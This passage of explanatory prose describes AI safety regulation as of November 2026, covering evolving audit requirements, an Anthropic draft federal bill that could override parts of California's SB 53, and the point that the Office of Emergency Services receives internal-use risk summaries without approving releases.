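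Outside requirements were still changing in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes audit rules taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress, while evaluators' access still depended on company policy. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would override significant parts of state law and could affect SB 53.

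Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a developer to get a public official's permission before release. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risk from internal use but doesn't approve that use, so the company's executives and board still decide whether to accept the risk.
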